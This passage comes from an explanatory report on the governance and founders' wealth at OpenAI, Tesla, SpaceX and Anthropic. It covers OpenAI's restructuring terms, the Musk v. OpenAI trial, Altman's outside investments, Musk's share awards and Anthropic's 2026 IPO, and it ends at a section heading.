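These figures imply a total value of about $500 billion. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI has sold new shares since the restructuring, which reduces every earlier holder's percentage, so the Foundation and Microsoft probably own somewhat less than the table shows.

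The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the caps and received a fixed share of the company. A simplified calculation shows what it gained and lost. Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for everyone with a claim on it, and C the sum of all the caps. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would get V − C once V exceeded C, and roughly nothing before that. Under the new one it gets 0.26 × V. The two are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, for example, the nonprofit would receive:

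| Value OpenAI produces | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is hypothetical, and the Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, which would narrow the gap in the last row. But the pattern holds for any total. The Foundation does better if OpenAI is merely a very successful company and much worse if OpenAI transforms the economy, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The fairness of the exchange depends on how likely that second outcome is. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* counted the deal's fairness among the questions the negotiations left open.

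### What the attorneys general required

The restructuring depended on the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

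Both officials agreed not to object in return for commitments. The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may observe its board meetings.

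The most unusual commitment is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' finances, when deciding safety and security issues. This is a much stronger duty than Delaware's statute imposes on other PBC directors, who balance these interests.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires that a majority of the company's directors be independent of management and that the company have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, which the statute doesn't require. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. The notice period gives the state enough time to prepare a lawsuit, though notice alone doesn't let it veto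 the change.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. One large counterexample is from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned in protest, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

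That episode supports Weissman's conclusion better than his reason for it. The board had full legal power to remove Altman and used it, but could not keep him out. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. Many of them may have signed out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had handled the removal badly, and nobody can say how many would have signed without the money. Still, any future board that wants to overrule the company's leaders will face a staff with far more money at stake.

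Another weak point of the new structure is that the boards overlap. Delaware requires only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company could also run it. OpenAI must train these directors each year on their separate duties, which is sensible but not a strong safeguard.

The other is the Foundation's own wealth. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), presents the Foundation's growing stake in the company as an advantage because the money will pay for philanthropy, starting with $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. But the stake also gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid bad news. A 10% fall in the company's value in October 2025 would have cost it $13 billion, more than half of that first commitment. Its directors are supposed to ignore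 this when they decide whether to halt a release, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether they do.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a safety issue. It would clearly cover a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it might not cover an update that flatters users, a target for how many users return each day, or a new way of selecting ads. If the company treats these as product decisions, its directors can weigh them against revenue in the usual way.

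### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. He left its board in 2018, founded the rival developer xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He argued that they had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched them. The claims that reached the jury were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means putting assets given for a charitable purpose to another use. He also accused Microsoft of helping.

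The Free Press Journal reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company, had wanted sole control of it, and was now using the courts to slow down a competitor.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Brockman's private diary attracted more attention than any other evidence. In August 2017, OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and its founders were arguing over whether to add a for-profit arm and whether Musk should control it. That month, Brockman asked himself in the diary what would get him to $1 billion. Forbes Türkiye's *Forbes 400’ün en zengin yeni üyesi* (2026) reports that he explained in court that he had wanted the "blood, sweat and tears" he had put into OpenAI to be worth something.

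Brockman also told the court that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not invested any of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Founders often receive shares in return for work rather than cash, so his admission that he had invested nothing is less damning than it may sound. It was awkward mainly because OpenAI was a charity when he started there.

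The diary is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while he helped decide OpenAI's structure, but much weaker evidence that wealth determined the decision. OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving it, and the company it set up two years later capped returns. People often want both to get rich and to do something worthwhile, so a diary entry about one wish doesn't show that the other was fake.

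The court never ruled on any of this. On 18 May, after about two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They decided that any harm to him had happened before the cut-off date under the statute of limitations, which limits how long a plaintiff has to sue. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims, along with those against Microsoft.

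According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that the verdict confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk wrote that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", according to The American Bazaar. He is right that the court did not decide whether they had betrayed a charitable trust, but that means his accusation also remains unproven.

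Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on questions of fact, such as when the deadline passed, and Fortune (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

The verdict therefore removed a threat to OpenAI's stock market plans without settling whether its founders had behaved properly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have their own authority over charities, had negotiated over the restructuring, which did not require them to decide what the founders had intended in 2017.

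### Two very different fortunes

Forbes estimated Brockman's wealth at $25.5 billion in September 2026 and ranked him 45th on the Forbes 400, its annual list of the richest Americans. He was the richest newcomer to the list. Bloomberg's estimate was almost the same, according to FutureSearch.

Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), which draws on Forbes, says that Brockman owns just under 3% of OpenAI, worth about $25 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. He has another $471 million in the payments company Stripe, his former employer. In September, OpenAI was discussing a new investment round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. Before allowing for new shares, a round at that price would add about $10 billion to Brockman's wealth, ten times what he had been hoping for in 2017.

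The same Forbes estimate put Altman's wealth at $3.3 billion, $1.1 billion short of a place on the list. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in salary in 2024. He has no direct shares in the company, only a very small indirect interest through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. He said in 2024 that he had no direct shares because he didn't want the seductions of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*).

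Nearly all of Altman's money is in other companies, and several of them do business with OpenAI.

### Altman's outside investments

Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, with the value of each holding at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported the main holdings.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
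|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million | Payment services |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Research partnership |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |

Cerebras has by far the largest contract in the table but matters least to Altman's finances. His stake would have been about 1% of his wealth even if it had grown tenfold. Helion made up roughly two-thirds of the total and deserves the most attention.

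Helion hopes to build the world's first commercial fusion power plant. It had no revenue when Altman testified, so its value rests entirely on investors' expectations. Altman first invested in 2015, put in another $375 million in 2021, and chaired the board until March 2026. He told the court that he owned about a third of the company. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy electricity later, and they made a second agreement in March 2026, but OpenAI has never received any power from Helion.

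Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), based on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a right for OpenAI to buy up to 50 gigawatts from Helion, about a tenth of average US electricity use. Such an agreement can help a startup long before it supplies any electricity, because a famous future customer makes it easier to raise money. The Journal also reported that Altman had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion when the startup was running short of cash.

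Altman's defence is that he recused himself, or stepped aside, from decisions in which he had a personal interest. He said of the 2024 agreement that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Musk's lawyer asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire.

This is a real safeguard because people without a stake in Helion had to approve the deal, but it covers only the end of the process. Altman could still propose the partnership and recommend it to the board, and the colleagues who negotiated it knew what their chief executive wanted. He also testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power. For years, he did this while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

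Altman was more directly involved in OpenAI's 2024 content deal with the social network Reddit, which he helped negotiate. His Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public two months earlier. If news of the deal had raised the share price by 10%, he would have gained about $60 million, or some 900 times his yearly salary at OpenAI. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action. He said the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background, and that it had to approve the final terms. He had sold the shares by the end of 2025.

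OpenAI's recusal rules can't cover what its investors do with their own money. The Journal reported that Altman asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to join a Helion funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a very hostile article that draws on later Journal reporting, says Thrive Capital, another large OpenAI investor, put money into Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. An investor who wants a larger share of OpenAI has an obvious reason to please its chief executive, but SoftBank and Thrive may also just think fusion is a good bet, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

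The same article puts Altman's Helion stake at $4.1 billion after the June round, which is more than Forbes's estimate of his entire fortune three months later. Forbes may have discounted the stake because he can't easily sell it, or subtracted debts, since he has borrowed against his startup shares. No one can check either figure against a public filing.

On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee requested documents on how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. In its letter, the committee named Helion and raised the possibility that charitable funds were "artificially increasing the market value" of companies in which an executive had an interest. A few days later ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's documents before its IPO. The SEC declined to comment. Neither request is a finding that Altman did anything wrong. Musk's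 accusations of self-dealing ended with the rest of his suit.

OpenAI has responded that it now has better procedures. Altman's investments had been one source of the old board's distrust, because some directors felt they couldn't tell how he might benefit from the deals he pursued. After he returned in 2023, a new board created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but it has not disclosed the details. Helion said that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board so that the companies could explore partnerships.

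### Altman's Vanity Fair interview

In a September 2026 interview, published on 5 October, Altman told Vanity Fair that he regretted not taking shares. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that he called the lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way. He explained that he used to be strongly motivated by money but no longer wanted more possessions. Asked whether he did the job for power instead, he said that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted to do interesting, influential work and leave a mark.

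He also promised that OpenAI would tell anyone thinking of buying its shares that "we are going to put the mission first". When the interviewer asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the stock fell, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He said OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. (Vanity Fair's parent company has a content deal with OpenAI, which the magazine disclosed on air.)

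This is easy to say before OpenAI has a share price. The remark may also help the company, since shareholders who had been warned would find it harder to complain later that they were misled. It is also hard to reconcile with reports from December that OpenAI wanted its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue. But because the statement is public, journalists and directors can hold Altman to it. The real test will come if the Safety and Security Committee wants to delay a profitable model when the share price is already falling.

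### Whether owning no shares removes the conflict

The case for a chief executive without shares is that owning them would give him a strong personal reason to avoid delays for safety testing. If Altman owned 3% of OpenAI, as Brockman roughly does, a 10% fall in its value would cost him about $2.5 billion. The economists' model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts that he would then put less effort into safety. Without shares, he can more easily accept a fall in the company's value.

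OpenAI's record gives this argument only modest support. The company released the flattering update, set the growth target of October 2025, planned erotica and began selling ads, all under a chief executive with no direct stake. Its investors and employees wanted growth, and Altman apparently did too, as it could bring him influence and a place in history. A leader clearly doesn't need shares to run a company commercially, though no one can know whether OpenAI would have pushed even harder if Altman had owned 3%.

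Owning shares does not reliably determine how people act, either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder whose OpenAI shares are now worth about $7 billion, voted to fire Altman in 2023, though he changed his mind within days.

A common reply to the worry about Helion is that Altman should have had OpenAI shares all along, because he would then lose money whenever OpenAI made a bad deal. The arithmetic doesn't bear this out. Suppose a chief executive owns a fraction s of a supplier and a fraction e of their own company, and the company overpays the supplier by an amount X. The supplier's owners gain X and the company's owners lose it, so the chief executive's net gain is:

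(s − e) × X

If a chief executive owns 30% of a supplier and none of the company, and the company overpays the supplier by $100 million, the executive gains $30 million. With a 3% stake in the company, the executive still gains $27 million. To cancel the gain, the executive would also need to own 30% of the company, which at OpenAI would be a stake worth over $250 billion. The calculation leaves out tax and any effect on either company's reputation, but these are unlikely to change the answer much. Selling the shares in the supplier would remove the conflict, and strict recusal would limit it.

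Owning OpenAI shares would also give Altman a direct financial interest in protecting the company. An executive with $25 billion in OpenAI and $1.7 billion in Helion would have little financial reason to harm OpenAI to benefit Helion. Altman has no stake in OpenAI and most of his wealth is elsewhere, so he has no comparable reason to put OpenAI first, and outsiders must rely on his character and the board's vigilance. Corporate boards usually pay chief executives in shares to align their interests with the company's, and typically bar them from taking large stakes in outside ventures. At OpenAI, however, shares would also strengthen his incentive to pursue growth, which the nonprofit's control is supposed to restrain.

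Altman seems to be right about trust, though perhaps not quite for the reason he gave. People can understand Brockman's interest in OpenAI from his percentage stake and the company's valuation. To understand Altman's, they would need to know what he owns across very many private companies, what each is worth, which of them deal with OpenAI or its investors, and which decisions he stayed out of. Most of what the public knows about this came out because Musk sued. The comparison isn't perfect, since Brockman also has a $471 million stake in Stripe, which deals with OpenAI.

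An IPO would help with part of the problem. A listed American company must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest, and its executives must report trades in its shares within two business days. OpenAI would have to disclose any sizeable new agreement with Helion and describe Altman's interest in it. It would not generally have to disclose which of its shareholders had invested in his other companies, or why. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. Until one happens, OpenAI could publish its conflict-of-interest policy and a list of the decisions from which he has recused himself, whether or not he owns shares in the company.

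## Elon Musk's share awards at Tesla and SpaceX

Musk's share awards at Tesla and SpaceX would be worth well over $1 trillion if he met every target, whereas Altman owns almost none of the company he runs. The awards matter to the debate over AI because SpaceX absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026, and because Tesla's award depends partly on sales of self-driving software and robots. When Tesla's board asked shareholders to approve its award, it argued that the company could not risk losing Musk while rivals were racing to bring AI products to market.

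### The Tesla award

Tesla's directors granted Musk 423,743,904 restricted shares in September 2025, equal to about 12% of the company, and shareholders approved the award that November. The full agreement, attached to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), divides the shares into 12 equal stages, which Musk has ten years to earn. To earn the first, he must bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet one operating goal. The second requires $2.5 trillion and two goals, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all 12. Tesla must reach each market value on average over six months.

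Four of the operating goals concern products:

- 20 million cars delivered since Tesla began
- 10 million subscriptions to its driving software, FSD
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

The other eight are levels of yearly profit before interest, tax and some other costs, ranging from $50 billion to $400 billion. Tesla has to reach the top level in three separate years. According to a press article that Tesla filed with the regulator, the full award requires profit to rise more than 24-fold from 2024, but the car goal requires average sales of only 1.2 million a year.

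Any goal counts towards any stage, so Musk could earn the first four stages by meeting product goals alone, with no increase in profit, if investors valued Tesla at $3.5 trillion.

If Tesla delivers its 20 millionth car and sustains a market value of $2 trillion, Musk earns the first stage of the award, which is 35,311,992 shares worth about $20 billion. He can vote the shares at once, but they don't fully belong to him until March 2033 at the earliest, and only if he is still chief executive or holds another approved senior post. He must also give back $334.09 for each share, the price on the day of the grant, in cash or shares. That comes to $11.8 billion, leaving him with $8.2 billion.

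| Stages earned | Market value | Operating goals met | Value of the shares | Value after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 trillion | 1 | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| 4 | $3.5 trillion | 4 | $140 billion | $93 billion |
| 8 | $5.5 trillion | 8 | $440 billion | $346 billion |
| 12 | $8.5 trillion | 12 | $1,020 billion | $878 billion |

The table assumes that the number of shares stays the same and that the price holds until Musk receives them. The "$1 trillion" in headlines is the figure before the deduction. *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger* (Kirkham, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Musk had met none of the targets and Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion.

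About 77% of the votes cast for or against the award were in favour. Tesla had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, which allowed Musk to vote his own stake of about 15%. Support among the other shareholders was therefore probably a little over 70%.

### The SpaceX awards

SpaceX's board made two awards before the company's IPO in June 2026. The first, in January, was for 1 billion restricted shares in 15 equal stages. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that the full award requires a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. None of the shares vest without the colony, whatever the company's market value.

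The second award, in March, was for about 300 million shares and depends on market value and on data centres in space. The data centres would need 100 terawatts of power, roughly 200 times average US electricity use. Wang and Saini equate this to 100,000 nuclear reactors of one gigawatt each.

SpaceX itself calls both feats "improbable," but the awards have no deadline as long as Musk stays employed there (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*).

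One stage of the Mars award is about 67 million shares, worth $9 billion at the planned IPO price of $135. Musk would not earn any of these shares by reaching a market-value target alone, but each carries ten votes, which he has been able to cast since the grant. At Tesla, by contrast, until Musk earns a stage, the company votes those shares in the same proportions as everyone else's.

Gerut estimates that the two SpaceX awards could be worth up to $1.1 trillion, while *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) gives about $737 billion. The lower figure looks right. A valuation of $1.8 trillion at $135 a share implies about 13.3 billion shares. At a valuation of $7.5 trillion, each share would be worth about $560, and 1.3 billion shares would be worth about $730 billion.

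Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told Kirkham that the pay package was a distraction from "the real story, which is complete control". Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the IPO. Gerut reports that he had 5.6 billion of the ten-vote shares, including 1.3 billion from the awards. Without the awards, he would still have had about 81% of the votes. The awards make his control last longer, because he could sell many of his other shares and keep the votes on these.

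Eric Hoffmann of the pay consultancy Farient Advisors put Musk's chance of meeting the Mars and data centre goals at "0.00%". If that is roughly right, the awards can hardly affect his decisions about Grok. His older stake matters far more. Fortune valued it at about $700 billion at the expected IPO price, so a 1% change in the share price would change his wealth by about $7 billion.

### What the targets leave out

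The Tesla targets cover cars, subscriptions, robots, robotaxis and profit, but none concerns safety, such as crashes or injuries. The agreement defines a robot as any mobile product that uses AI, other than a vehicle. Under this definition a cheap gadget counts as much as a capable humanoid, although directors must interpret the goals in good faith. The known SpaceX targets don't cover AI safety either. Musk has long described a Mars colony as insurance against human extinction, which is a safety goal of a kind, but that goal doesn't limit how SpaceX develops AI.

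One clause in the Tesla agreement affects safety indirectly. From September 2028, Musk can earn stages of his award on market value alone if something outside Tesla's control seriously hinders the goals for driving software, robots or robotaxis. Examples in the agreement include laws and enforcement policies that restrict these products. So if regulators kept Tesla's robotaxis off the road after a series of crashes, Musk might still earn shares, as long as the market value stayed high enough for a year.

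This gives Musk less reason to fight a sensible safety rule, since he could obey it and still receive the award. It also weakens the penalty for building something regulators consider unsafe, though a ban would probably still hurt the share price. Tesla's disinterested directors would have to decide whether a ban that followed Tesla's own crashes was really outside its control.

At the same meeting, shareholders rejected a proposal to look into adding sustainability measures to executives' pay. It received about 9% of the votes cast for or against.

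### Supporters and opponents

Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, responded to critics that Musk "gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals". John Foley, who heads the Financial Times' Lex column, wrote in a comment Tesla reproduced that the award was "by no means money for nothing". Charles Schwab's fund management arm and Florida's State Board of Administration, which invests public pensions, also supported the award. Tesla (2025) pointed to a twentyfold rise in its market value between March 2018 and August 2025, a period when Musk's pay also depended on performance. That is an impressive record, but Musk already owned a large part of the company, and nobody knows how much less he would have achieved without the extra shares.

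SpaceX has the simpler defence that investors knew what they were buying. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told Gerut, "If you don't like it, you don't have to buy it at that price." This is a good answer for people who chose to buy at the IPO, but it works less well for savers whose index funds must hold every large listed company.

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise big investors on how to vote, both opposed the Tesla award. Glass Lewis (2025) called it "excessively dilutive". Issuing 12 new shares for every 100 existing ones would cut other shareholders' percentage stakes by about a tenth. They would hardly mind if Tesla had become eight times as valuable in the meantime, but the objection is stronger if the board could have kept Musk with a smaller award.

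Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the award because of its size, the dilution and Tesla's dependence on one person. The Californian pension fund CalPERS also opposed it. New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, said Musk had "already badly damaged" the company. SHARE (2025), a Canadian group that works with institutional investors, argued that Tesla needed better oversight because its performance was declining. It noted that the share price in September 2025 was 27% below its 2024 peak until Musk bought shares.

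Critics also doubt that Tesla's directors are independent enough to bargain with Musk. Glass Lewis opposed two of the three directors up for election in 2025, and one of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, won only 65% of the votes. The board told shareholders that it had considered Tesla's future without Musk and didn't think shareholders deserved that future. Directors who believe this have little bargaining power, whether or not they are his friends.

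Merger talks between Tesla and SpaceX provide some evidence on the other side. Committees of directors at the two companies held the talks in late 2026. Barclays analysts estimated that a merger would give Musk 56% of the votes in the combined company, even if he met none of his Tesla targets, Kirkham reported. The talks ended in December because the committees could not agree on valuation and other terms, according to *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026). The directors therefore gave up a deal that would have given Musk the control he wanted, though the reported dispute was over the terms, not his power.

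### Musk's argument for control

Musk says he wants the votes more than the money, for the sake of safety. On a call with investors in October 2025, he asked whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" if he were to "build this enormous robot army". Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, recorded his demand for about 25% of Tesla's votes. Musk had said in 2024 that this share would give him influence but still let other shareholders overrule him. Meeting every target in the Tesla award would give him about 29%.

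The worry is reasonable. A million robots could do a lot of harm in the wrong hands, and a founder who cares about that risk might not want short-term investors to be able to replace him with someone who doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given special voting rights to people or bodies they trust to protect their missions.

But control protects the public only if the person who has it uses it well. The Grok image scandal happened while Musk controlled xAI. The argument for 25% also depends on other shareholders being able to stop him, which they can't do at SpaceX.

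Even if Musk should have the votes, he doesn't necessarily need hundreds of billions of dollars as well, because a company can separate the two, as Anthropic has done for its founders. Tesla would find this hard to copy, because stock exchange rules generally stop a listed company from reducing existing shareholders' voting power by creating a new class of shares. But Tesla could still have agreed to give Musk votes for meeting safety conditions instead of for raising its market value.

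### The Delaware case

Tesla's 2018 award to Musk had a similar structure, with 12 stages and targets for market value and operations, but consisted of stock options. He had met all of the targets by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025). Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, had sued over the award on the company's behalf.

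In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that Musk was Tesla's controlling shareholder and had failed to prove that the award, then worth about $56 billion, was fair to the company. It ordered Tesla to cancel the options (O’Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). Shareholders voted for the award again that June, but the court refused to change its decision.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options on 19 December 2025. Its judges had "varying views" on whether he or the directors had done anything wrong, so they ruled only on the remedy. Cancelling a contract is supposed to return both sides to where they started, which was impossible because Musk could not get back six years of work. The court awarded $1 in nominal damages, according to Today’s General Counsel's *Delaware Supreme Court Restricts Musk’s Compensation Remedy* (2026). It did not decide whether the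 options award had been fair, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). While the appeal was pending, Tesla had made an interim award valued at $26.06 billion, which later became void, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026).

A shareholder like Tornetta could not bring such a case today. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home to Texas as well, and Gerut reports that a SpaceX shareholder would need to own 3% of the company to sue over his pay, a stake worth $54 billion at a valuation of $1.8 trillion. Tesla has the same threshold, and about a quarter of the votes supported repealing it in November 2025.

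### Research on executive pay and product safety

*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) is the best-known study of whether executives' pay affects product safety. Chief executives have a job and a reputation to lose, so boards often expect them to be too cautious and give them stock options to offset this. An option's value can't fall below zero, which makes risky decisions more attractive. The researchers suspected that options might also make executives careless about safety.

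The researchers examined companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, according to Public Citizen, and calculated what share of each chief executive's pay came from options, averaged over two years. Companies with a higher share were more likely to recall a product afterwards, and had more recalls. The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or had long led it.

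The study shows a correlation, which may arise because boards that want a bold strategy choose both generous options and riskier products. It didn't examine restricted shares, which lose value when the price falls and so should encourage more care. Tesla's 2025 award consists of restricted shares in name, but Musk must give back $334.09 for each one, so he gains only from growth above that price, as he would with an option.

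The market-value targets add to the effect. Suppose Tesla has met one operating goal and is worth $1.9 trillion, and Musk could rush out a product that is equally likely to raise or lower Tesla's value by $200 billion. Existing shares, including Musk's, would gain nothing on average. But if the gamble succeeded and the new value lasted, Musk would also earn the first stage of the award, worth $9.2 billion after the deduction. If it failed, he would lose nothing that he had already earned from the award.

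Musk founded SpaceX and has run Tesla since 2008, so based on the study's results, the link between options and recalls should be weaker in his case. A founder may care more about the company's reputation, or may be too rich for another award to matter much. But some link could still exist, and the companies in the study were very different in size from Tesla.

Later work points to financial targets more generally. In 2017 the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found higher rates of workplace injury at companies that had met or just beaten analysts' profit forecasts than at those that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending. The study concerns employees, not customers, but its findings fit the economists' model of measured and unmeasured tasks.

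Tesla's directors could have rewarded safety directly, at least for robotaxis, because crashes per mile are fairly easy to count. They could have made the robotaxi goal depend on a crash rate below that of human drivers, which would cost Musk little if the cars are as safe as he says they will be.

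## Anthropic's stock market listing and its founders' wealth

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. At the offering price, each of its seven co-founders had a stake worth about $20 billion, most of which they have promised to give away. They could do that and still control most shareholder votes, because Anthropic has separated voting power from financial ownership more completely than Tesla or SpaceX has.

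### What the offering raised

News reports gave the sum raised as $81 billion, $107 billion or $119.5 billion, depending on which shares they counted. The lowest figure covers the 980 million shares in the original offering. That amount alone exceeded the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The middle one adds shares sold privately at the same price to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. The highest, which Anthropic (2026) gave when the sale closed, also includes 147 million shares that the banks running the IPO had an option to buy.

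| What the figure counts | Shares sold | Sum raised at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Original offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Original offering and private sale | 1,293 million | $107.3 billion |
| Both, plus the banks' extra shares | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of the total, before fees. Existing shareholders received the rest for 23.6 million shares. Even if one founder had sold all of those shares, that founder would have given up only about a tenth of their stake, so all seven founders are still heavily invested. Several of the companies in the private sale also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, and some of their $26 billion will probably return to them as revenue.

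Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. The closing price was 17% above the offering price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors who bought in the IPO had a combined paper gain of $16 billion after one day. Anthropic had set aside at most 20% of the shares for ordinary savers (Revell (2026), *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so most of this gain went to funds and other institutions.

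Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the price had fallen to $87.64 by the close on Monday 23 November. Chief executive Dario Amodei's stake lost about $5.7 billion in value between the first trade and that close.

### Seven nearly equal stakes

The founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. The table uses share counts from the S-1, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

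| Co-founder | Role | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 | Left after giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $20.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Chris Olah | Leads interpretability research | 242.9 | $20.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $20.1 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | Heads the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $20.1 billion | $4.0 billion |
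| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | $20.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $20.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $19.2 billion | $3.8 billion |

Each count includes about 2.2 million stock options. The cost of exercising them barely affects the stake's value, because the options would make up less than 1% of it even if they were free to exercise. On the day of the filing, journalists' estimates of the same holdings ranged from $14 billion to $30 billion each, because they had to guess the share price. Benjamin Mann, an eighth early employee, is often called a co-founder too, but the S-1 does not list him as one or disclose his stake.

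Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, called it unusual to give all the founders the same thing. Equality has a safety advantage because no founder stands to gain much more than the others from moving fast. But it also means that all seven, unlike Altman and Brockman at OpenAI, have the same conflict of interest.

### The Amodeis' pay
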